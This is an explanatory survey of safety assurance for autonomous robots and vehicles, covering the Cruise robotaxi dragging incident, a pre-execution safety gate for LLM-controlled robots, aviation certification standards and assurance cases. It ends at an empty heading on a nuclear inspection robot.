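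The software estimated the point of impact from the positions of objects it had been tracking just before the collision. The woman was lying so low that the relevant laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the resulting track placed her at the side of the car. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over.

The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. About 0.05 s after stopping, the car moved off again, reached 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet. It stopped only because her body made one wheel turn differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, the manoeuvre might have continued for up to 100 feet, according to *Lessons from the Cruise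 Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024).

City emergency responders had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting their work. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have led Cruise to program the immediate pull-over, although the only reason the investigation gives is reaching a minimal risk condition. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape along the door, but it was the wrong fallback with a person under the car. The car pulled over because its software had located her incorrectly.

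Cruise had planned for uncertainty about what its car had hit. After a collision, the software treated any object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, so Exponent found that the failure to classify the woman consistently did not contribute to the decision to move. The software had no equally cautious rule for an unreliable position estimate. It had braked for something in front of the car moments before it inferred a side impact, and a check that compared those two results could have kept the car where it was.

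The consequences of the two possible errors were also very unequal. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car, D the harm of driving on if so, and B the harm of blocking the lane if not. Pulling over causes less expected harm only if:

p × D < (1 − p) × B

If dragging somebody is 1,000 times worse than blocking the lane, the car should move out of the lane only if the probability that it would drag somebody is below about 0.1 per cent. Such a low estimate is hard to justify just after the car has hit something it could not reliably track.

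Cruise changed the collision software and recalled all 950 units with the old version. It reported that the car would have stayed still with the update. It also estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles by the time of the accident. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 40 per cent if the rate is one per 10 million miles, and about 5 per cent if it is one per 100 million. One accident is too little evidence to establish the rate, but it fits the higher rate better.

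### A gate for robots that take spoken or written commands

A robot that accepts commands in ordinary language can get a new task at any time, so some pre-deployment checks must be repeated before each task. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, April 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that makes such checks and then authorises the command, rejects it, or defers it to the user.

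First, a language model lists possible hazards from the command, the surroundings and what the robot knows about the person it is serving. It also lists important facts that are missing. The system then tries to match each hazard to a library of templates, which give conditions for preventing it. Finally, a program without a language model applies the following rules in order:

1. If a severe hazard cannot be prevented, reject the command.
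2. If it is unknown whether a severe hazard can be prevented, ask the user.
3. If a hazard has no template in the library, defer the command until the user has added one.
4. If a critical fact is missing, or the language model is unsure about a critical hazard, ask the user.
5. Otherwise, authorise the command.

The third rule is a sensible response to unlisted hazards if the language model detects them. But it gives the user a difficult job, because someone who can say what is in a bottle may not be able to write the conditions under which a robot can carry it safely.

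Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate on a synthetic set of 230 commands, labelled safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They compared it with two language models that made the decision from a single prompt, and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check commands against constraints. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o, now an old model.

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands deferred |
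|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate was by far the best at separating safe commands from unsafe ones. The test included 100 unsafe commands, so even if they were typical of real ones, accepting none of them would be consistent with a true acceptance rate of up to about 3 per cent.

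SafeGate's results are much weaker on ambiguous commands, where the right answer was to defer and ask for more information. It did so for little more than a quarter of them. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that its deferral needs more work, but do not report how many of the other ambiguous commands it authorised. GPT-4o alone asked about nearly all the ambiguous commands, but it also deferred 48.2 per cent of the safe ones, against 4.8 per cent for SafeGate. Someone who gave 40 safe commands a day would face about 19 unnecessary questions from GPT-4o and about two from SafeGate.

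In a simulated home, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. The test included no safe tasks, however, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored just as well. The tests on a physical robot gave only qualitative results.

If the robot violates a safety condition during a task, SafeGate halts it and blocks all further actions. This prevents the planner from overriding the monitor, but it assumes that halting is safe. A robot that halted in the forklift lane could not move out of the way.

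### When people can take over

Researchers have proposed that a system in operation ask a person when a case looks unfamiliar, meaning that the inputs differ from its training data. Bensalem and colleagues point out that this does not show whether the system is still within its operational design domain. The warehouse robot may flag new staff uniforms as unfamiliar, although they don't affect safety, and mistake a thin film of water for a dry floor, although the water doubles its braking distance. The engineers therefore need direct checks on conditions such as grip and lighting as well as a measure of unfamiliarity.

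They also need to know how quickly people respond. Exponent reviewed research on human drivers and gives typical times from a hazard's appearance to the driver's response:

- Most drivers respond within 1.5 s to an obvious hazard directly ahead.
- Attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 s on average if they expect the hazard.
- Drivers take about 2 to 3 s if the hazard is unexpected and it is dark.

These people were already driving. A remote operator must also notice the request, look at the video and work out what is happening, so these times are better treated as a minimum. Even 1.5 s is sometimes too long. The warehouse robot travels 2.25 m in that time, so a supervisor with a stop button could not protect a person standing 2 m in front of it.

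At Cruise, remote staff in Arizona could help a car only after it sent a request, and they could not steer it. Koopman reports that the car sent a request after the collision but moved without waiting for a reply. First contact and the final stop were 8.8 s apart. If the car had sent a request when it first stopped and someone had replied 8 s later, the reply would have come about a second after the dragging ended. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote confirmation before moving.

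Waiting would not have guaranteed a good response. The first video clips the remote staff received showed the impact but not the dragging. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors told the emergency services about the injured woman, although the remote staff clearly realised that the car had hit a pedestrian. A bystander called the emergency services about two minutes after the crash.

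The number of requests matters as much as the speed of each answer. Suppose one operator looks after 20 warehouse robots, each robot asks for help once every ten minutes on average, and each request takes 30 s to handle. The operator then has ten minutes of work every ten minutes, and because requests do not arrive evenly, a queue will form and keep growing. With five robots, the operator is busy only a quarter of the time, and most requests get a prompt answer.

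The worst-case wait can also be much longer than the average. If a fire alarm makes all 20 robots ask for help at once, the last one waits nine and a half minutes before the operator looks at its request. Each robot must therefore be able to reach a safe place without the operator, even if the operator usually answers in 8 s.

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) can help engineers check whether a specification covers the human side of a handover. It sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into 21 categories, which cover alerts, a safe mode after a failure, signs of operator fatigue, and a person's authority over restarts, among other things. An engineer can use the categories to spot a missing requirement, for example that the robot must not restart until someone has checked underneath it. Drills are needed to test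 whether operators can meet the requirements in time, with a realistic number of robots and some of them requesting help at the same time.

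## Assurance levels and what certification asks to be shown

A short drill with one operator may be enough evidence that a handover works if it protects only boxes, but a handover that protects people needs more evidence. Certification standards turn this judgement into grades called assurance levels. Each level sets how much rigour engineers must apply when they show a property, such as consistency or safe escalation. The level usually depends on how much harm a failure could do.

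The assurance level determines how much evidence is needed to show that a system has a property, such as "the robot stops within two seconds of detecting a person." It determines whether a colleague's review of the braking code is enough, or whether a separate team must also test every branch of the code. A supplier who advertises "level A" software is describing how carefully programmers developed it, not what it does. If engineers mistakenly copy too long a time limit into the stopping rule and nobody notices, the robot will stop too late even if its software meets the strictest level.

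### Levels A to E

Aviation engineers start by working out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed or misbehaved. ARP4754, a set of guidelines for developing aircraft and their systems, bases the development assurance level on the worst of these outcomes. DO-178C, the software standard, then sets objectives for each level. For some objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking.

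| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | Objectives with an independent check | What tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition that can change a decision on its own |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
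| C | Major: a much heavier workload for the crew, or some injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: a slightly heavier workload or some inconvenience | 26 | 2 | Every high-level requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B but requires independent checks on twelve more objectives than level B does, so its extra rigour comes mostly from having other people check the same things.

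The design also affects the level. If a catastrophe would require two independent parts to go wrong, ARP4754 allows engineers to develop both to level B instead of one to level A. They then have to show that the parts are independent, which would not be true of two braking controllers that rely on the same distance sensor.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. Engineers assign a level to a safety function, such as an emergency stop, according to how much it has to reduce a risk, which depends on how often the danger arises and how severe it is. For a function that works continuously, level 4 allows less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, and level 1 allows less than one per 100,000 hours. DO-178C gives no failure rate for software at any level.

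The link between rigour and safety is plausible, but nobody has measured it well. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, found little compelling evidence that standards for safety-critical software work. Aviation software has an excellent safety record, but careful developers might have achieved it without its software standard, and very rare failures are hard to count. Graydon and Holloway also note that no DO-178C objective measures safety, or even correctness, directly. Each objective concerns something an assessor can check, such as whether engineers reviewed the requirements.

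### What the standards require of requirements

ARP4754 calls for engineers to validate the requirements and the assumptions behind them. A requirement is correct if it is unambiguous, verifiable, necessary and consistent with the others. A set of requirements is complete if a system that met it would satisfy customers, users, maintainers and regulators in every mode of operation. Engineers can support claims of correctness and completeness with reviews, analysis, models, tests and experience of similar systems, and they need more evidence at higher assurance levels. SAE International publishes the current edition, ARP4754B, and issued additional explanations in *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026).

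DO-178C assumes that a safety analysis of the whole system has already produced the right system requirements, and its objectives concern whether the software meets them. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), the standard demands that software requirements be accurate, unambiguous, consistent, verifiable, traceable, sufficiently detailed and free of unintended functions.

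Traceability has to work in both directions. At level A, engineers trace each system requirement through two levels of software requirements to the source code and the tests. They also trace each piece of code back to a requirement. Code that traces to no requirement counts against the applicant, even if it works. Zietsman, who wants similar rules for documents that govern AI systems, calls a set of requirements complete when everything upstream has evidence downstream and there is an upstream reason for everything downstream.

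Even a set that passes this test can omit a hazard. Suppose the warehouse robot's engineers produce this table:

| Hazard | Requirement | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot hits a person | Stop within 2 s of detecting someone within 2 m | Braking module | A dummy stands in the aisle |
| The robot blocks an escape route | Leave the aisle within 10 s of an alarm | Evacuation module | An alarm sounds during a shift |
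| The robot runs out of power in an aisle | Return to the charger at 20% charge | Battery module | The robot drives until its charge is low |

The table traces every hazard to a test and every test back to a hazard. But if the analysts never thought of a load falling off the robot, the table has no row for that hazard, and therefore no empty cell where a reviewer could notice the omission. Deleting any of the three rows would also leave a fully traceable table.

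Tracing code back to requirements can sometimes expose a missing hazard. For example, a programmer worried about tall stacks of boxes might add code that makes the robot brake gently when it carries one, and a reviewer might then find that this code traces to no requirement. If the reviewer asks why the code is there, the team will discover the hazard. Removing the code without asking would make the table complete again, but the boxes would be more likely to fall.

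Engineers can replace some reviews and tests with proofs under DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C. It adds objectives for the ways in which a proof can mislead:

- The formal version of each requirement must have the same meaning as the original.
- The method must be sound, which means that it never reports a property as true when it might be false.
- Engineers must verify the assumptions that the proof relies on.
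- They must check that they set the analysis up correctly, and explain any discrepancies in its results.

If proofs also replace measuring how much of the code the tests exercise, engineers must show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output. This checks the requirements for missing cases, but DO-333, like DO-178C, leaves missing hazards to the system's safety analysis. Some tests on the actual hardware are still required.

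### The Overarching Properties

Many DO-178C objectives assume that engineers write requirements in several tiers and then program them line by line. In December 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) held a workshop to condense such objectives into a few that would suit any technology. The resulting group settled on three Overarching Properties, which Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains in detail:

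- Intent: the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete when compared with the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: under foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation matches the defined intended behaviour.
- Innocuity: if the implementation contains anything that the defined intended behaviour does not require, that part has no unacceptable impact.

The desired behaviour consists of the needs and constraints of everyone with a stake in the product, including those from regulations and the safety assessment. The defined intended behaviour is the record of this desired behaviour, which could be a list of requirements, a set of formulas or a model. The foreseeable operating conditions are all the known normal and abnormal conditions inside and outside the system. An impact is unacceptable if it undermines the safety assessment. The group avoided the words "requirement", "verification"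 and "validation" because people tend to ignore the definition of a word they think they already know.

A product can have one of these properties and lack another. If Kelly is right that the major systems worked to specification at Warsaw, the A320's braking logic had Correctness but lacked Intent.

Innocuity deals with functions that the requirements don't call for, which often come with reused components. Suppose the warehouse robot's motor controller, bought from a supplier, includes a remote steering function that the warehouse never uses. Tests based on the robot's requirements may never exercise this function, because the requirements don't mention it. The engineers have to disable it or show that a stray signal cannot turn the robot towards someone. Innocuity is also a safeguard for requirements that come from design decisions rather than from a higher-level requirement. Safety analysts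 have to review these requirements.

Level A and level D products need the same three properties, Intent, Correctness and Innocuity, but with different amounts of evidence. Assurance levels appear in a separate constraint rather than in the statements of the properties. This constraint requires a stronger demonstration of Intent at higher levels. Holloway expects it to increase the effort spent on Correctness and Innocuity as well, and suggests broader wording in case it does not.

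Approving a product on this basis requires believing that it has all three properties and that no other property is needed. Holloway calls the second belief an assumption. Since 2016, supporters of the properties have challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three but still should not fly. Nobody had done so by 2019, though Holloway accepts that this does not prove the assumption.

The definitions make such a counterexample hard to find. Suppose the safety assessment overlooks falling loads and no stakeholder mentions them. The desired behaviour then includes nothing about them, so an accurate record of it has Intent, and a robot that drops boxes on people could have all three properties. Defenders could correctly reply that the fault lies in the safety assessment, but the properties do not cover how well analysts perform it. They also depend on stakeholders knowing enough to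 say what they need.

### Where the other properties belong

Intent, Correctness and Innocuity cover most of the properties that engineers check in a formal specification, but some fit only loosely.

| Property | Where it belongs | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Intent | If stakeholders want incompatible things, an accurate record is contradictory too. The conflict then appears under Correctness, because no implementation can match the record. |
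| Case completeness | Intent | An abnormal input may be missing if nobody recorded it as a foreseeable condition. |
| Hazard completeness | Intent, through the safety assessment | The properties require an assessment but do not cover how well analysts carry it out. |
| Strength | Intent if a rule is too weak, Correctness if a proof is vacuous | The same successful proof can hide either fault. |
| Semantic correctness | Intent | Close fit. |
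| Executability | Correctness, if the product includes a runtime monitor | The record does not have to be executable, so a product without a monitor can still qualify. |
| Safe escalation | Intent for the handover rules, Correctness for the trigger and the backup controller | An operator is neither hardware nor software, so evidence about people has to come from elsewhere. |

Consistency and escalation need particular care. Checking consistency while writing the record takes less work than waiting for the evidence on Correctness, which may reveal a conflict only after programmers have built most of the system. For escalation, the engineers have to list a busy or absent operator among the foreseeable conditions. Otherwise they could show that the robot sends every request correctly without considering whether anyone will answer.

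### A case study of a drone component

In *Overarching Properties as means of compliance*, Daw, Beecher and colleagues applied the properties to one component of a drone that steers around obstacles. The component is an onboard mathematical model that estimates from sensor readings how the drone will move. DO-178C suits such a model poorly because engineers would have to write and test detailed requirements for the intermediate values in its equations, even though only the final outputs matter for safety. The team therefore proposed using the Overarching Properties for this component and existing standards for the rest of the drone.

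The team used a second, highly accurate model of the drone's movement as a specification. That model is too large to use in flight, and its running time is too unpredictable. The on-board model approximates it, and the permitted error for each output depends on how the steering software uses that output.

The team wrote an argument for each property:

- For Intent, the team claims that the larger model describes the drone accurately and that the permitted margins are tight enough for safe steering. It also claims that the requirements correctly cover abnormal inputs, numerical instability, memory and timing.
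- For Correctness, it claims that the on-board model meets these requirements throughout the conditions in which the drone can safely fly. If an output falls outside its margin, a further analysis has to show that the steering remains safe.
- For Innocuity, the team first listed reasons why the claim might be false and then turned them into claims to support. The list includes known faults that remain in the software and instability caused by approximate calculations. The team also rules out common sources of surprises, such as external libraries and machine learning.

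The case depends heavily on the larger model. If that model predicts a tighter turn than the real drone can make, the on-board model can have the same error and still pass every comparison with it. The team therefore adds arguments about how engineers calibrated the larger model with data from real drones and how they validated it.

Under the proposed process, the developer and the regulator agree on a planned argument before development. The developer then adds the evidence, and the regulator reviews the result. Daw and colleagues found that engineers who are used to listing activities have to learn to write statements that can be true or false, such as "every output stays within its margin" instead of "we tested the model". They also worried that so much freedom might overwhelm regulators, so they discussed reserving the properties for components that existing standards do not suit.

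The study shows that engineers can turn three abstract properties into claims about a real kind of component. Its focus was writing the arguments, so it does not show how reliably regulators would spot a bad argument.

### Objections and replies

*From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway, 2025) responds to five misconceptions about the Overarching Properties. One is that the properties are fundamentally new; Daw and Holloway reply that they only restate principles behind existing standards. This is reassuring, but it also means that the case for the properties rests on the same weak evidence that those standards work.

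Critics also call the properties too abstract to use. Daw and Holloway cite 14 case studies, including the drone model, a compiler and several systems with machine learning. The developers of one system, a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft's backup battery, established Innocuity but could not fully show Intent or Correctness because they could not show that their data represented real conditions well enough. Daw and Holloway count this as a success for the properties because applying them exposed the gap. That is reasonable, but it does not show that the properties can support an approval, and Daw and Holloway do not report that a regulator has approved any of the 14 on this basis.

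Daw and Holloway have a stronger reply to the claim that the properties suit only aviation. Only four parts of the text are specific to aircraft, and these are easy to adapt. They also find the same three concerns in standards for cars, railways and medical devices. The highest integrity levels in railway standards, for example, require independent verification and often formal methods.

Daw and Holloway say that a checklist works when developers and regulators already agree on the objectives, in response to people who expect the properties to work as one. With a new technology, the developer also has to propose the objectives and explain why meeting them would be enough. This gives regulators more to judge, a burden that was a concern in the drone study.

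The remaining misconception equates the properties with qualities such as robustness or explainability. Daw and Holloway put the required degree of robustness under Intent, and the tests and reasons for trusting them under Correctness. They divide generalisation, a system's performance on new inputs, in the same way, but put safety on inputs outside the tested range under Innocuity. This stretches the original definition of Innocuity, which concerns surplus parts of the implementation. A photograph taken in fog is an unusual input, and Correctness already covers known abnormal conditions.

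### Guaranteed safe AI

Aviation assigns each component a single assurance level. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes grading three parts of the safety argument separately. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

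| Component | A weaker form | A stronger form |
|---|---|---|
| World model | No explicit model, only assumptions buried in training data | A model that experts have audited |
| Safety specification | None | A formal definition of the harm to avoid |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | A proof that covers every input |

Dalrymple and colleagues accept forms of assurance between no guarantee and a full proof. A reliable upper bound on the probability of violating the specification qualifies, as does an estimate of the probability of harm that converges as computation increases.

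Grading the verifier, the specification and the world model separately shows where an argument is weak, which a single grade would hide. For example, engineers might prove that the warehouse robot always stops in time, using a precise specification and a world model in which every floor is dry. The verifier and the specification would deserve high grades, but the world model would not.

These grades also differ from aviation levels A to E. An aviation level sets what engineers must show, based on the severity of a failure, before they have produced any evidence, while a verifier's grade describes what its developers have achieved. A regulator could combine the two by deciding how high each grade must be for a given severity.

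Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should include every potential future effect that matters to the safety specification, which is a very demanding condition. For a warehouse robot, this raises the same difficulty as showing that a list of hazards is complete. Overestimating the danger from known effects helps but does not reveal unknown ones.

The scheme is a research proposal with no standing in aviation certification. Its main practical successor is Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme has funded work on all three components.

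### Aviation standards for machine learning in late 2026

DO-178C's method of tracing each requirement to the lines of code that implement it doesn't work for machine learning, because nobody can identify which weights in a neural network implement a requirement. This is true even if the finished network always gives the same output for the same input. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, SAE International's analysis of the gaps in existing standards, was a first step towards a replacement.

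Since 2019 a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, has worked on a new standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The committee opened a draft for comment in August 2025, but publication has slipped. In mid-2025 EUROCAE aimed to publish by the end of that year, and in August SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists the document as a draft and gives a target of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to follow the standard in mid-2027 with reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

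According to Zietsman, the new standard puts more weight on a complete operational design domain, on tracing data and trained models, and on statistical limits to performance. Tracing data has the same weakness as tracing code. Developers can document the origin of every training image and still have no image of a worker carrying a sheet of glass.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also writing rules. In November 2025 it published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

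EASA also publishes technical guidance in a concept paper. EASA (2026) put out a new version for comment until 12 August, adding reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, a family of techniques based on explicit rules. The paper sorts AI applications into three levels by how people and machines divide the work, not by how rigorous the evidence must be. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it works with one, and at Level 3 it provides "advanced automation", where the person may be remote or absent. If no pilot is in the cockpit to take over a difficult case, developers need evidence that a remote operator or an automatic backup can do so in time.

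## The assurance case: joining the separate claims

Suppose the warehouse robot's engineers have a hazard list, a realizability check, a proof and the results of a handover drill, all as rigorous as their assurance level requires. They still have to explain why these together show that the robot is safe enough to use. An assurance case sets out that explanation so that others can examine it.

SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club, describes what a case contains. The main parts are:

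- A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the robot stops before it reaches a person standing in its path".
- Evidence is the material behind a claim, such as a proof, a test record or the minutes of a review.
- An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to support a larger claim.
- Context fixes what the claim is about, for example which robot and which warehouse.
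- An assumption is a claim that the engineers accept without giving evidence for it.

Engineers often draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Kelly developed in 1998. In GSN, a claim is called a goal, an argument a strategy and a piece of evidence a solution. The notation has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Engineers start with one goal at the top of the diagram and divide it into smaller goals until each is supported by a solution.

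*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical GSN diagram. The diagram's top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate, and one branch contains the argument that the engineers have dealt with each identified hazard. The statement "All hazards have been identified" appears beside this branch as an assumption, even though hazard completeness is one of the hardest properties to show.

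The assurance case should also treat each environment assumption as a claim with its own evidence. For example, if a proof assumes that the floor is dry, the assurance case should include evidence that it is.

### Well-defined, complete and valid requirements

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote reusable argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They had in mind a driverless vehicle that carries equipment over reasonably well-kept ground, and a surveillance drone. Their top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. It rests on three other claims: that the requirements capture all the necessary safety behaviour, that the system meets those requirements when it enters service, and that it will continue to meet them.

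The template for requirements divides the first of these again:

| Claim about the requirements | What it means | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| They are well-defined | They are clear, testable and feasible, and do not contradict one another | Reviews by qualified people, and formal notation where possible |
| They are complete | They address every applicable safety issue, from deployment to disposal | A hazard analysis that links each hazard to a requirement, and a register of relevant laws and standards |
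| They are valid | Meeting them would make the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable | Risk assessments, simulations and a comparison of the costs and benefits of further controls |

Bloomfield and colleagues accept that these qualities overlap, but they argue that a case needs all three because requirements can have one and lack another. The warehouse robot could fail in any of these ways:

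- "Stop promptly when someone is close" describes the right behaviour, but no test can settle whether the robot has obeyed it. The requirement is not well-defined.
- A precise and adequate set of rules about collisions may say nothing about falling loads. The set is incomplete.
- "Stop within ten seconds when a person is within 2 m" is clear, and it fills the row for collisions in the hazard table. A robot that obeys it can still hit someone at full speed, so the requirement is not valid.

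Formal notation helps mainly with the first quality. Written as a formula, the ten-second rule would be just as dangerous.

Validity also depends on assumptions about people. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of assuming that pedestrians always use the crossings. They recommend recording and reviewing such assumptions, partly because people may behave differently once they know that a vehicle has no driver.

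The template changes when a component learns from data. Engineers cannot fully describe everything a camera might see, so Bloomfield and colleagues treat the training data as the source of most detailed requirements. "Well-defined" then applies to the labels. For example, the box that marks a car in a picture must enclose the whole car without a wide margin. "Complete" covers every way the component could contribute to a hazard. "Valid" requires someone to relate performance thresholds, such as a limit on missed detections, to the risk of an accident.

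### Requirements from hazardous scenarios

The Adelard template gives engineers a way to judge a set of requirements. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, concentrate on where the requirements come from. Their process, developed at the University of York, runs alongside ordinary safety engineering and builds up the argument as follows:

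1. Define the operating context. This consists of the tasks the system performs by itself, a model of the domain in which it works, and the scenarios it may meet there.
2. Identify the hazardous scenarios. Each combines an operating scenario, the relevant state of the environment and a decision by the system.
3. Write a safe operating concept, which sets the requirements and limits that would make those scenarios acceptably safe.
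4. Turn the concept into safety requirements for each level of the design, and show that the design at that level satisfies them.

In this form, the danger of a worker hidden by a pallet is that the robot decides to keep its speed as it approaches a junction between two aisles where the worker is about to step out. This gives a requirement that the robot slow down at blind junctions.

The result depends on how much detail the domain model contains. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a model of an office might list walls and doors without their material, even though a laser sensor may fail to detect a translucent door. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they recommend listing children and adults separately instead of "people". However, too much detail makes the number of combinations too large to analyse.

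SACE does not allow the bare assumption in the GSN example. It marks the list of hazardous scenarios with a black square, which means that engineers must supply a further argument for trusting the list. The operating context and the safe operating concept have the same mark. SACE also has a separate branch for the claim that the system remains safe outside its operating context, whether a person has taken over or the system has left that context by accident.

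Hawkins and colleagues take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input to the process, and they do not cover the safety work that continues after deployment. The Adelard templates cover part of that work with a separate argument about changes to the system in service.

### The warehouse robot's argument

With these ideas, the engineers can join the separate claims about the warehouse robot into one case:

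- Top claim: the robot is acceptably safe to carry goods in this warehouse.
  - Context: dry, level floors, trained adult staff on foot, no forklifts, and a dated hazard list that names its authors.
  - Argument: the robot is safe if its rules deal with the hazards, it obeys the rules, and something else keeps people safe when the rules no longer apply.
    - Claim 1: the requirements address the hazards that matter. Evidence: the hazard analysis, accident records for similar robots, and warehouse trials.
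    - Claim 2: the formulas express the requirements. Evidence: example behaviours that warehouse staff have accepted or rejected.
    - Claim 3: the rules are realizable and the proofs are not vacuous. Evidence: the results of both checks.
    - Claim 4: the implementation satisfies the formulas. Evidence: a proof about a model of the robot, and tests that compare the robot with the model.
    - Claim 5: the environment assumptions hold. Evidence: measurements of the floor's grip, and observations of how staff move around the robot.
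    - Claim 6: handover is safe. Evidence: an analysis of the switching distance, and drills with the operators.

Each row of this table removes one claim from the case to show why that claim is needed. In every row, all the proofs about the robot's model still succeed.

| Claim removed | What could happen | What the engineers can no longer conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazards | The robot brakes for someone, and its load falls on them | Meeting the requirements keeps people safe |
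| 2. Meaning | The robot stops for a moment and then creeps into the person | Obeying the formulas means meeting the requirements |
| 3. Realizable, not vacuous | The modelled robot never enters shared mode, so the proof covers no meeting with a person | The proofs describe what the robot does near people |
| 4. Implementation | The robot runs a newer version of the software than the one in the model | The real robot obeys the formulas |
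| 5. Assumptions | Someone walks towards the robot, which stops within its two seconds but hits them first | Obeying the formulas prevents collisions in this warehouse |
| 6. Handover | The robot halts in front of a fire exit and calls an operator who has gone home | The robot is safe when its normal rules no longer apply |

The realizability half of claim 3 is needed because engineers often write the proof before anyone has built the robot, and such a proof can succeed with contracts nobody could implement, as happened with the students' microwave ovens. If a real robot obeys its rules for every permitted input, that already shows the rules are realizable.

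### Evidence from a model of the robot

Keeping an assurance case up to date takes a lot of work. Each change to the software may invalidate a proof, and someone has to notice this, repeat the proof and replace the old result. Yan and colleagues have automated much of this work for robots.

Engineers provide an assurance case with empty places for evidence, a list of requirements in English, and a model of the software in RoboChart, a language for drawing a robot's behaviour as states and transitions. The process has four steps:

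1. An engineer rewrites each requirement by filling in one of nine templates, and records which claim in the case the result will support.
2. A program turns the completed template into a formula.
3. One of three tools checks the formula against the model. FDR, a model checker, handles the order of events, deadlines and deadlock. PRISM, another model checker, handles probabilities and averages. Isabelle, a theorem prover, can show that a model never deadlocks even if the model contains real numbers, which FDR cannot handle.
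4. A program attaches the result to the claim and deletes the previous result.

When the model changes, engineers rerun the process, and the new results, including failures, replace the old ones. A claim that has lost its support therefore no longer looks proved. But the program does not add the counterexample, so an engineer has to open the checking tool to find out what went wrong. If a requirement changes, an engineer has to fill in its template again.

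Yan and colleagues tried this on a mail robot, the voltage controller of a painting robot, the safety monitor of an underwater vehicle, and a robot that unscrews laptop screens. The four systems needed only 12 formulas in total. The generated formulas led to the same verdicts as those experts had written for the same requirements in earlier work. Generating the formulas and inserting the evidence took less than 0.7 seconds per system, while an engineer took 5 to 10 minutes to fill in a template.

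The mail robot shows how much judgement is left. Its top requirement is to deliver the mail, which it cannot do if its battery runs out on the way. Three software requirements are supposed to deal with this, and PRISM is the tool that checks them:

- The probability of running out of power is below 0.5 at each of the eight offices. A robot that ran out on every trip could pass, if it was equally likely to do so at each office, because the probability at each would be only 0.125.
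- The robot makes more than eight moves on average before it runs out. It starts with 20 units of charge and uses one per move, so it cannot run out in fewer than 20 moves.
- There is at least one path on which the robot never gets stuck. A single lucky run is enough.

A robot that ran out of power in 999 of 1,000 runs could satisfy all three. The diagram would still show three claims under the top requirement, each supported by evidence. Yan and colleagues claim only that their method links every formal requirement to a result, and they acknowledge that the whole case also depends on whether the claims and requirements are adequate.

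A template's formula can also differ from its English wording. Yan and colleagues use the template "When A occurs, B shall also be seen" for a robot that must raise a flag when it finds dangerous gas. The formula forbids any event between A and B except a repeat of A. But the check covers only events that happen, so a robot that found gas and then froze without raising its flag would pass. A separate deadlock check can catch this failure, provided that someone realises the assurance case needs both checks.

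### The nuclear inspection robot

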